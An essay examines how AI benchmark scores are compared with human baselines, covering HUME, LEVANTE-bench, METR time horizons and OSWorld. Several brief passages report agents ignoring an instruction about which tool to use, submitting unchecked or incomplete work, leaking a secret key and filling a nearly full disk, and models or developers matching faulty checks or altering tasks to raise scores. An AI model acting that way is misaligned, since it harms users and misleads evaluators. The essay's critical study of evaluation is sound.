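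Low scores from both people and models are a reason to inspect the test items. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that generates embodied tasks automatically. On one of these tasks, judging whether an object is in view, people scored 62% and the best of eight models scored 50%. The task sounds very easy, so a human score of 62% is suspicious. The software might, for instance, count an object as visible when only a sliver of it shows.

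Researchers can find out why people failed an item by giving it to several careful people with plenty of time. If they agree on a different answer from the key's, the key is probably wrong. If they can't agree, the question is unclear or the picture doesn't contain the answer. If they give the key's answer, the item was sound and the first group found it hard or rushed.

### When models score higher than people

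The same set of automatically written tasks includes a counting task with mirrors. People scored 83% on it, and all eight models scored between 87% and 98%. The models may really be better at the task, or people may have misunderstood whether to count reflections. *HUME* examines cases where models outscore people in much more detail, for text.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. People did 16 of the tasks that researchers use to compare these models, which involved labelling the emotion or sentiment of a text, grouping texts by topic, ranking documents by relevance and rating how similar two sentences are. People averaged 77.6% over 26 combinations of task and language. Three models scored higher, with the best at 80.1%, and ten scored lower.

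On some tasks the models were far ahead. When choosing one of six emotions for a short post, people matched the answer key on 45.8% of the posts and the best model on 75.4%. (The 87.1% that the paper's discussion compares with the human score is the model's average over four English classification tasks.) When grouping research papers by subject, people scored 49.2 and the best model scored 84.6, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the key's categories.

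El Assadi and colleagues doubt that the models understand emotions or research fields better than people do. They think the models score highly because they consistently reproduce the choices in the answer key, including the arbitrary ones. For example, a post by someone who feels like a "noob" when customers make stupid jokes could be labelled sadness, anger or surprise, and a paper about learning from sound and video could belong with computer vision, audio processing or machine learning.

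A simple example shows how this could put a worse model ahead. Suppose that 20% of the answers in a key are wrong. On the correct 80%, people are right 95% of the time and a model 85%. On the other 20%, people almost never give the key's wrong answer, but the model has learned the labellers' habits and gives it half the time. People then score $0.95\times0.8$, or 76%, and the model scores

$$0.85\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.78.$$

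The model appears to beat people by two points only because it repeats mistakes.

HUME's own results for grouping texts fit this explanation. The agreement column below gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two people form identical groups and about 0 when their groups match no better than random ones would:

| Texts to group | Agreement between people | People | Best model | Model's lead |
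|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles about cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 2.4 |
| Sentences in four languages | 0.42 | 65.2 | 74.8 | 9.6 |
| Reddit discussions | 0.34 | 68.8 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Research papers | −0.001 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 35.4 |

In HUME, the less people agreed, the further ahead the best model was. Ambiguous categories could explain this pattern, but so could a task that was hard for these people, even with a perfect answer key. Two laypeople who sort X-rays by disease will disagree and score badly, even if biopsies have confirmed every label. Testing specialists, which HUME didn't do, would separate the two explanations. If specialists agree with each other and with the key, the task was hard for the first group, but if they disagree too, the categories are probably ambiguous.

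El Assadi and colleagues found more direct evidence of a faulty answer key in the Russian part of a sentence-similarity test. Some pairs of texts are marked as identical in meaning although one contains facts that the other lacks, and some texts include page numbers and advertisements picked up from web pages. The human score on this part was 58.7, and the best model's was 69.5.

Noisy labels are a weaker explanation for the models' lead at ranking documents. People agreed fairly well on these tasks, with correlations of 0.64–0.85 between their rankings, so El Assadi and colleagues regard ranking as one of the more reliable tests. On the English ranking tasks, people scored 87.2 and the best model scored 96.4. In Arabic, people were well ahead of every model at judging sentiment (95.0 against 77.5) and similarity (67.5 against 40.9).

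The overall ranking depends heavily on the doubtful tasks. El Assadi and colleagues recommend replacing the emotion labels, the research papers and the Russian similarity ratings. Without these three, people would average 81.1 and the best model 80.7, so people would move from fourth place to first. Dropping tasks on which people did badly is bound to raise their rank, so it wouldn't be fair to declare them the winners on this basis. But the change does show that fourth place is weak evidence of how well people understand text.

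The study is also small. Two people did each English task and one did each task in the other languages, with 20–50 items per task. All were male co-authors aged 20–35 with experience in language processing. Their 45.8% on emotions is 22 posts out of 48, with a 95% Wilson interval of 33% to 60%. The best model's 75.4% is well above that interval, though other people might label emotions quite differently.

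### How agreement limits a score

Inter-rater agreement helps to show how much a score against a single key can mean. The two people who labelled emotions in HUME gave the same answer for 52.1% of the posts. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, and the statistic kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often people use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the emotion labels, kappa was 0.39, which implies that about 21% of the answers would have matched by chance.

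Agreement also limits how well two people can score. Where they give the same answer, both can be right, but where they differ, at most one of them can be. If they agree on a share $A$ of the items, their average score can't exceed

$$A+\frac{1-A}{2}=\frac{1+A}{2}.$$

With $A=0.521$, these two people could not have averaged more than 76% against any answer key with one label per post.

They scored 30 points below the limit, so disagreement between them can't fully explain the shortfall. If 45.8% is the average of their two scores, neither gave the key's answer for at least 15 posts. Those posts are the best place to start rechecking the labels.

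The limit that human agreement sets on people's scores doesn't apply to a model, which can match the answer key more closely than any two people agree with each other if it has learned how the labellers decided. High agreement also doesn't prove that the key is right. Two people who agree on everything can still score zero if the key is wrong throughout or they share the same misconception.

El Assadi and colleagues propose that leaderboards report agreement next to the models' scores, and that benchmark makers fix or drop tasks with a kappa below 0.4. The first proposal seems clearly right. A strict cut-off is harder to apply with so little data, because a kappa of 0.39 from two people and 48 items has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. With different posts, the emotion task could easily have been on the other side of the cut-off.

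*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) checked answer keys with a larger group. The study took 30 items from each of nine text benchmarks on subjects such as morality, irony and what other people believe, and had 117 people on Prolific rate the possible answers, with about ten responses per item. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7% of the time. They matched 88% of the time on simple ethical questions but only 45% of the time on whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would earn 50%.

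For example, the answer key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means definitely supportive. A model that scores 100% on such items has not learned to judge them as most people would.

Participants also reported how confident they were, and many were confident in ratings near the middle of the scale. This suggests that they saw the remark or action as partly supportive or partly wrong, rather than having no idea how to rate it. On some items about irony and fantasy, people confidently chose ratings at opposite ends of the scale, so almost nobody's rating was close to the average.

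For subjective questions like these, Ying and colleagues want researchers to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. They distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from human-like performance, which includes having similar doubts and making similar mistakes. Their 30% mismatch can't serve as an estimate for benchmarks in general, because they deliberately chose subjective tasks. Questions with one correct answer, such as how many chairs are in a room, don't require a range of opinions.

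### Whether the same items are hard for both

If difficulty depended only on the item, people and models would fail the same ones. *StateSight* tests this by sorting its 60 shared puzzles into a version of the four combinations. It counts a puzzle as easy for people if at least 80% of the 30 adults solved it and as hard if fewer than 70% did, then splits the puzzles by whether neither, one or both of two models solved them. Puzzles that are easy for people but that both models fail are the best candidates for revealing an ability that models lack. With 30 people, a puzzle's success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the space between the 70% and 80% cutoffs prevents some misclassifications but not all.

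The largest comparison of this kind with pictures is *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which tested models and 1,547 children aged 5–12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks, including vocabulary, mathematics and mental rotation. The test gave harder items to more able children, so the share of children who solved an item is a misleading measure of its difficulty. The paper therefore uses a statistical model that, like a mixed-effects model, separates each child's ability from each item's difficulty, and that also allows for guessing.

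Across the six tasks, those that were harder for children also tended to be harder for the more capable models, though the match was weaker than the match between two random halves of the children. Within a task, the correlations between children's and models' item difficulties were mostly positive but small. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Children found it easier to rotate flat shapes, while models did better with three-dimensional ones.

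Small correlations can also come from noise. If $R_h$ and $R_m$ are the reliabilities of the human and model difficulties (how closely a repeat of the measurement would reproduce them), then the correlation that researchers observe is about

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_m}.$$

If item difficulty for people and for models is measured with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between them shrinks to 0.32. A baseline with three answers per item measures difficulty noisily, so it will understate how similar people and models are. Human noise is less of a concern in LEVANTE-bench, which has more than 300,000 answers from children. But every model scored near chance on mental rotation, so differences in their scores between items were mostly luck. On mathematics, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every item right, so their scores had no differences between items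 to correlate with the children's.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares how hard questions are for language models with several measures of how hard they are for people. The correlations were weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. In HUME, the Spearman correlation between human and language model scores was 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. This compares scores on whole tasks, so agreement on single items could be much lower.

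Human and model difficulty seem to match more closely when the difficulty comes from sentence structure. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tests sentences that at first lead readers to a wrong interpretation. The order of difficulty across six sentence types was similar for people and for models of all sizes. Larger models also matched people more closely on which individual items were hard.

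Researchers therefore can't rely on human results to predict which items will be hard for a model. If they use people's success rates to build "easy" and "hard" versions of a benchmark, a model may do equally well on both. They also can't infer from a model's failures what people would find hard. In *Embodied First Exam*, the three strongest agents succeeded most often at transporting objects (38%) and least often at using tools (11%), but Wang and colleagues' main results don't include people, for whom the order of difficulty might be different.

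### Completion time as a measure of difficulty

Human success rates can't rank the difficulty of tasks that nearly everyone completes. People completed almost all the tasks in EmbodiedEval, yet models did worse on those that needed more steps. A measure of length, such as the number of steps or the time a person takes, can therefore separate tasks that have similar human success rates.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a measure of model ability on this idea in March 2025. It timed skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fitted a curve to each model's results:

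$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. $\beta$ describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ is 0.6 and the horizon is an hour, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

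Unlike accuracy, a time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so it can measure progress over many years as long as someone keeps adding longer tasks. In METR's first results, the best model had a horizon of just under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Models have improved a great deal since then, and timing people on tasks that last days or weeks is slow and expensive.

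The main criticism is that these tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and usually a score that software can calculate, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can take over any five hours of an engineer's job. Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Copying out a thousand addresses takes hours but little skill. A strong chess player may need only a minute to solve a problem that most people can't solve at all.

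The result also depends on who is timed. METR's participants had relevant skills but were usually new to the particular code or problem. On some of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer five hours could therefore take a maintainer an hour or less, and a model's horizon would be shorter if METR timed maintainers instead.

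## Judging a claim that a model has passed human performance

Leading models now score above the student baseline on MMMU, and GPT-6 Astra finishes most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. Models are also said to have passed human performance on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. The human baseline is 72.36%. The best model scored 12.24% when the benchmark came out in April 2024, and by August 2026 the top scores were between 86% and 90%. Enough is public about the human baseline and the model scores to check what the comparison means.

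*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks for a virtual computer running Ubuntu Linux. A task might be to fill the background of an image with green or to move data from several documents into a spreadsheet. The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both, and controls the mouse and keyboard. When it stops, a script checks the state of the computer, for example whether the saved file has the right contents.

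Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the feature requested, and an agent gets credit for saying so. An agent that called every task impossible would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested. If 8.1% is treated as the chance level, the best model, at 12.24%, covered about 6% of the distance between chance and the human score of 72.36%. Dividing the model's score by the human score, without adjusting for chance, gives 17%.

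### How people scored 72.36%

The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. Xie and colleagues recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. Their description of the test doesn't give the number of students, but the percentages they publish fit one result per task, with 267 successes in 369. The counts below follow from those percentages:

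| Time the person needed | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 minute | 106 | 90 | 84.9% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 148 | 120 | 81.1% |
| More than 3 minutes | 115 | 57 | 49.6% |
| All tasks | 369 | 267 | 72.4% |

(The paper gives the slowest group's share of the tasks as 30.17%. This must be a misprint for 31.17%, since the three shares otherwise add up to 99%.)

The median task took 112 seconds, though many took 15 minutes or more. Of the 102 failures, 58 came from the slowest group. That doesn't prove that long tasks are hard for people, because someone stuck on a short task also takes a long time and often fails.

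Xie and colleagues mention that people make careless errors, especially in repetitive work such as copying and pasting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the benchmark in detail and notes that the paper doesn't analyse the human errors further. Epoch AI guesses that the errors came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, faulty tasks and too little motivation for the harder ones. It also suspects that many of the longest times came from students learning an unfamiliar program such as GIMP, an image editor.

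Testing students who didn't know the software probably lowered the human score by many points. If people who used these programs every day had solved the slowest tasks as often as the students solved the middle group, they would have scored about 82% overall. This is only an illustration, and a modest one, since regular users would presumably have made fewer mistakes on the quicker tasks too.

### How models passed the human score

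The 12.24% came from GPT-4, which worked from a text description of the screen. The best result from screenshots alone was 5.8%. Models also had to finish within 15 steps, while most later results come from runs of up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, so some of the progress since 2024 comes from giving agents more steps.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to August 2026. Yutori sells computer-use agents of its own, but the scores come from a workbook that OSWorld's makers maintain. These are some of the milestones, with the original 2024 result first:

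| Date | System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Single model | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Single model | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Framework | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Framework, ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Framework | 74.5% |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | Single model, specialised | 80.4% |
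| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 86.0% |

The project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, explains the three types. A general model can do many things, including using a computer, while a specialised model is trained specifically to use one. An agentic framework is a harness that organises one or more models into a workflow, where one model might plan the steps and another find the right place to click.

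The first score above the human baseline came from a framework that made ten attempts at each task and submitted the one it judged best, while the students' score counts one result per task. This method is stricter than counting any success in ten, because the framework had to choose without seeing the answer, but it still raises scores. With GPT-5 alone, the same framework averaged 62.6% on single attempts and scored 69.9% when it could choose from ten.

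The December 2025 lead of 72.6% to 72.36% was also tiny, amounting to less than one task, and the framework's score came from a single run. Even if we treat the 369 human results as independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the human score runs from 68% to 77%. It would be wider if a few students did all the tasks. With ten students doing about 37 tasks each and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the interval would be roughly 64–79%.

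In the December result, the best system matched the students' score but had ten times as many attempts. In February 2026 a framework passed the human score with one attempt per task, and in April two single models did the same, Kimi K2.6 with 73.1% and Holo3 with 80.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 was nearly 14 points ahead of the students. Luck can't plausibly explain a lead that large, but a change in the tasks might.

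### A baseline for tasks that have since changed

In July 2025 OSWorld's makers, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, released a repaired version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on more than 300 pieces of feedback. Some tasks relied on websites that had changed or begun to block suspected bots. Others had unclear instructions, or checks that rejected correct work. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A correct answer can either change the blank line between them or leave it alone, so the repaired version has to accept both.

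XLANG Lab reran the models on the revised tasks but took the human figure of about 72% "from our original study". There is no sign that it retested people. Every score in the table after the first is therefore a result on the revised benchmark compared with a human score on the original.

Repairing a check could raise the human score as well. The original benchmark listed changing the background of VS Code, a program for writing code, as impossible, although an extension makes it possible. A student who found the extension would have failed the task in 2024 and would pass it now. To match Claude Fable 5's 86.0%, people would need about 317 successes on the 369 tasks instead of 267. About half of their 102 failures would have to become successes on the revised tasks, which is conceivable given some 300 reported problems, though it seems like a lot. To match the top framework's 90.2%, about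 two thirds of the failures would have to become successes.

Other repairs should raise models' scores without changing people's. Some websites block suspected bots, which stops an agent but usually not a student. XLANG Lab gave agents a way around some of these blocks and replaced some of the websites.

The repairs may also have fixed more checks that rejected correct work than checks that let mistakes through. Much of the feedback came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, and a company has much more reason to report the first kind of fault when it affects its own agent. This imbalance is only a suspicion, since XLANG Lab looked for both kinds.

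Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab had updated about another 10% of the benchmark's instructions since July 2025. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live websites, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits them. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and its check depends on the exact layout of TripAdvisor's pages. Such changes also make it hard to compare models over time. If a task was impossible to pass in 2024 and someone repaired it in 2025, a model tested after the repair can gain a point without being any better.

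A new human test would have taken little work compared with the repairs. At an average of five minutes per task, one person could attempt all the tasks in about 30 hours, or several people could share them. Benchmark makers can reduce that work further by keeping each participant's result for each task, so that they can reuse the results for unchanged tasks and test people only on the revised ones. Until they run that test, they should report the human score with the version and date of the tasks it describes.

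### What a high score on OSWorld requires

Epoch AI describes most of the tasks as simple, realistic parts of larger jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. Most take fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands, and only 5% take more than 50. One of the review's two authors examined every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample.

Nearly half of the tasks require little clicking. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typing commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. Most people would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a few lines of Python instead, because the benchmark checks only the finished file.

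Using code is a legitimate way to do the tasks, and the students were free to use it too, but it weakens the claim that a model handles windows and menus better than people. The official results mark which systems had a separate channel for running code. The framework that scored 90.2% had one and Claude Fable 5 did not. Claude Fable 5 could still have used code, because an agent can open a terminal on the screen and type commands. Epoch AI saw models without coding tools download software for editing spreadsheets.

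Some scripts don't check every part of the instruction. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the task was to cut a clip from a video using GIMP, and the agent used a command-line program instead. A student who followed the instruction and used GIMP had a harder task. Xie and colleagues count this kind of task among those where agents do better than people, while noting that the agent ignored the instruction.

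Epoch AI also judged about 10% of the tasks to have serious errors. In one, the stored answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. If every faulty task rejected correct work, a flawless participant would score about 90%, close to the current record. The true limit is uncertain because XLANG Lab may have since repaired some faults, and others cause checks to accept bad work. One check for zooming out of a spreadsheet accepts a view too small to read. But a model that scores well above the limit has probably learned to match faulty checks, as models on other benchmarks have learned to match noisy labels.

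Ambiguity is harder to count. One instruction says to "align" a textbox to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether a sensible reader could tell which was meant. Epoch AI suggests that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people solved 72%, but that limit covers only the ambiguities that made people fail. Students may have guessed the intended meaning of many other ambiguous tasks. An agent that guesses well on such tasks gains points for interpreting instructions rather than for using a computer.

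### OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026 the same lab released a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its 108 tasks have an estimated median length of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. One task is to file an expense claim for a conference trip. The agent has to read the travel policy, find the receipts in an email inbox and check them against a bank account. It also needs the traveller's employee number, which appears only in an earlier claim. A new email may change the task halfway through.

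Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where tasks take a few minutes, compared with the students' 72.36% on the original OSWorld. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, it completed at best 20.6%.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average and counts as complete only if the agent passes them all. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 54.8% on that measure. Epoch AI charts complete tasks, while Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% on partial credit and completed about 14% of the tasks.

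OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The earlier result to compare with 72.6% is 54.8% if the score includes partial credit, and 20.6% if it counts only complete tasks. Agent S3 also scored 72.6%, by coincidence, on the original OSWorld, just above the human score of 72.36%. That human score applies only to the original benchmark, so comparing GPT-6 Astra with it would not show that the model has reached human level on OSWorld 2.0.

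Yuan and colleagues give no human success rate beside their model results, so a claim that a model has passed human performance on their tasks would have no basis. They did check that the tasks can be done and estimate how long they take. Two people worked through each task from start to finish, and Yuan and colleagues revised or removed tasks that turned out to be impossible or unclear. To estimate a task's length, they had two annotators each give a range, then took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator said 10–30 minutes and the other said 1–2 hours, the midpoints would be 20 and 90 minutes and the estimate $\sqrt{20\times90}\approx42$ minutes.

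These checks don't tell us what an ordinary person would score, and it would be a mistake to assume 100%. Suppose that someone has a 98% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints and that slips are independent. The chance of passing them all is

$$0.98^{27}\approx0.58.$$

A careful person could fail more than 40% of tasks under this rule. Real errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, which would leave more tasks error-free, but people unfamiliar with the software would also make more errors. The 20.6% may be much closer to what some people would score than it looks.

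The estimated times show that people and agents struggle with partly different things. Of the tasks estimated to take a skilled person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy, based on the average partial score of five models. In one task, the agent has to close a pop-up that moves around the screen. People can easily follow it with the mouse, but an agent works from a still image, and the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks.

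OSWorld 2.0 does solve one problem of the original by keeping the tasks, websites and software fixed within each release. Any correction creates a new release, and Yuan and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different releases. If someone does test people on OSWorld 2.0, it will be clear which release the human score belongs to.

### Parity on a benchmark and parity at work

Even a perfect comparison on OSWorld would cover only short tasks with a definite end, and most jobs include longer ones. Yuan and colleagues compared how four models did on OSWorld 2.0 tasks of different lengths. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that should take a skilled person less than 45 minutes. None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest tasks, which should take a person 2.7 to 6 hours.

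An employer's standard also differs from a human baseline, because the employer decides what counts as good enough and even a good employee may sometimes fall short. A model can therefore beat the baseline and still not be good enough for the job. The students who set OSWorld's baseline failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 failed about one in seven, which could still be too many for someone who has to find and correct the mistakes.

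Some weaknesses that matter at work hardly show on short tasks, such as adding page numbers. On OSWorld 2.0, agents often guessed when they should have asked the user, missed messages that arrived halfway through, and submitted work without checking it. When a visa application lacked financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted it incomplete.

A high partial score doesn't establish that a model has passed human performance. An agent that passes 25 of a task's 27 checkpoints has still failed to complete the task. Whether its work is useful depends on how easily someone else can find and supply what is missing.

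Employers also care about how an agent gets a result. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent asked to upload a software project also published a secret key that was in one of the files. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio. Yuan and colleagues report these side effects separately from the completion score, so an agent can be scored as finishing a task even if it did damage that would get a person into trouble.

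### Questions to ask about the claim

The order below puts first the questions that can invalidate a comparison altogether. The later ones limit what it means.

1. Did people and the model do the same version of the tasks? On OSWorld they did not. If there is no newer human score, ask for both scores on the tasks that have stayed the same.

2. Did the same scoring rule apply to both? A partial score on OSWorld 2.0 can be three times the share of tasks completed, and neither number belongs beside the 72.36% from the original benchmark.

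3. Who were the people, and does the claim concern people like them? An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day is a different opponent from a student who is opening LibreOffice for the first time.

4. What exactly produced the model's score? It may be one model or several, with one attempt or ten. "AI passed humans on OSWorld" was true of a system with ten attempts in December 2025 and of a single model only in the following April, going by the official results.

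5. Did both sides do the task in the same way? If the claim is about using menus and windows, look at the tasks that can't be solved by typing commands.

6. Is the lead larger than the uncertainty, and who measured it? LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5% on OSWorld, while the official result is 72.1%. The human score lies between them, so the model has passed people on one website and not on the other. XLANG Lab also says that some developers altered tasks to get higher scores, which is a reason to prefer results that the benchmark's makers ran themselves.

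7. What would a flawless participant score? With faults in about a tenth of the tasks, a rise from 86% to 90% may reflect better computer use or a better match with faulty checks. Someone has to read the failed tasks to find out.

8. How far are the tasks from the activity in the claim? OSWorld's median task took a student less than two minutes. A claim about office work needs evidence from tasks as long and as untidy as office work, graded by someone who would have to use the result.

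The strongest claim these questions allow for OSWorld is fairly narrow. By August 2026, a single model with one attempt per task had completed 86% of a set of short tasks in common Linux programs. Computer science students who were new to those programs had completed 72% of an earlier version. The model would probably beat similar students on the current version too, since they would have to fail about half as often as the first group to match it. It is unclear whether the model would beat people who know the software. I roughly estimate that regular users would complete 82% of the original tasks, and adding a few points for repaired checks would put them about level with the model.
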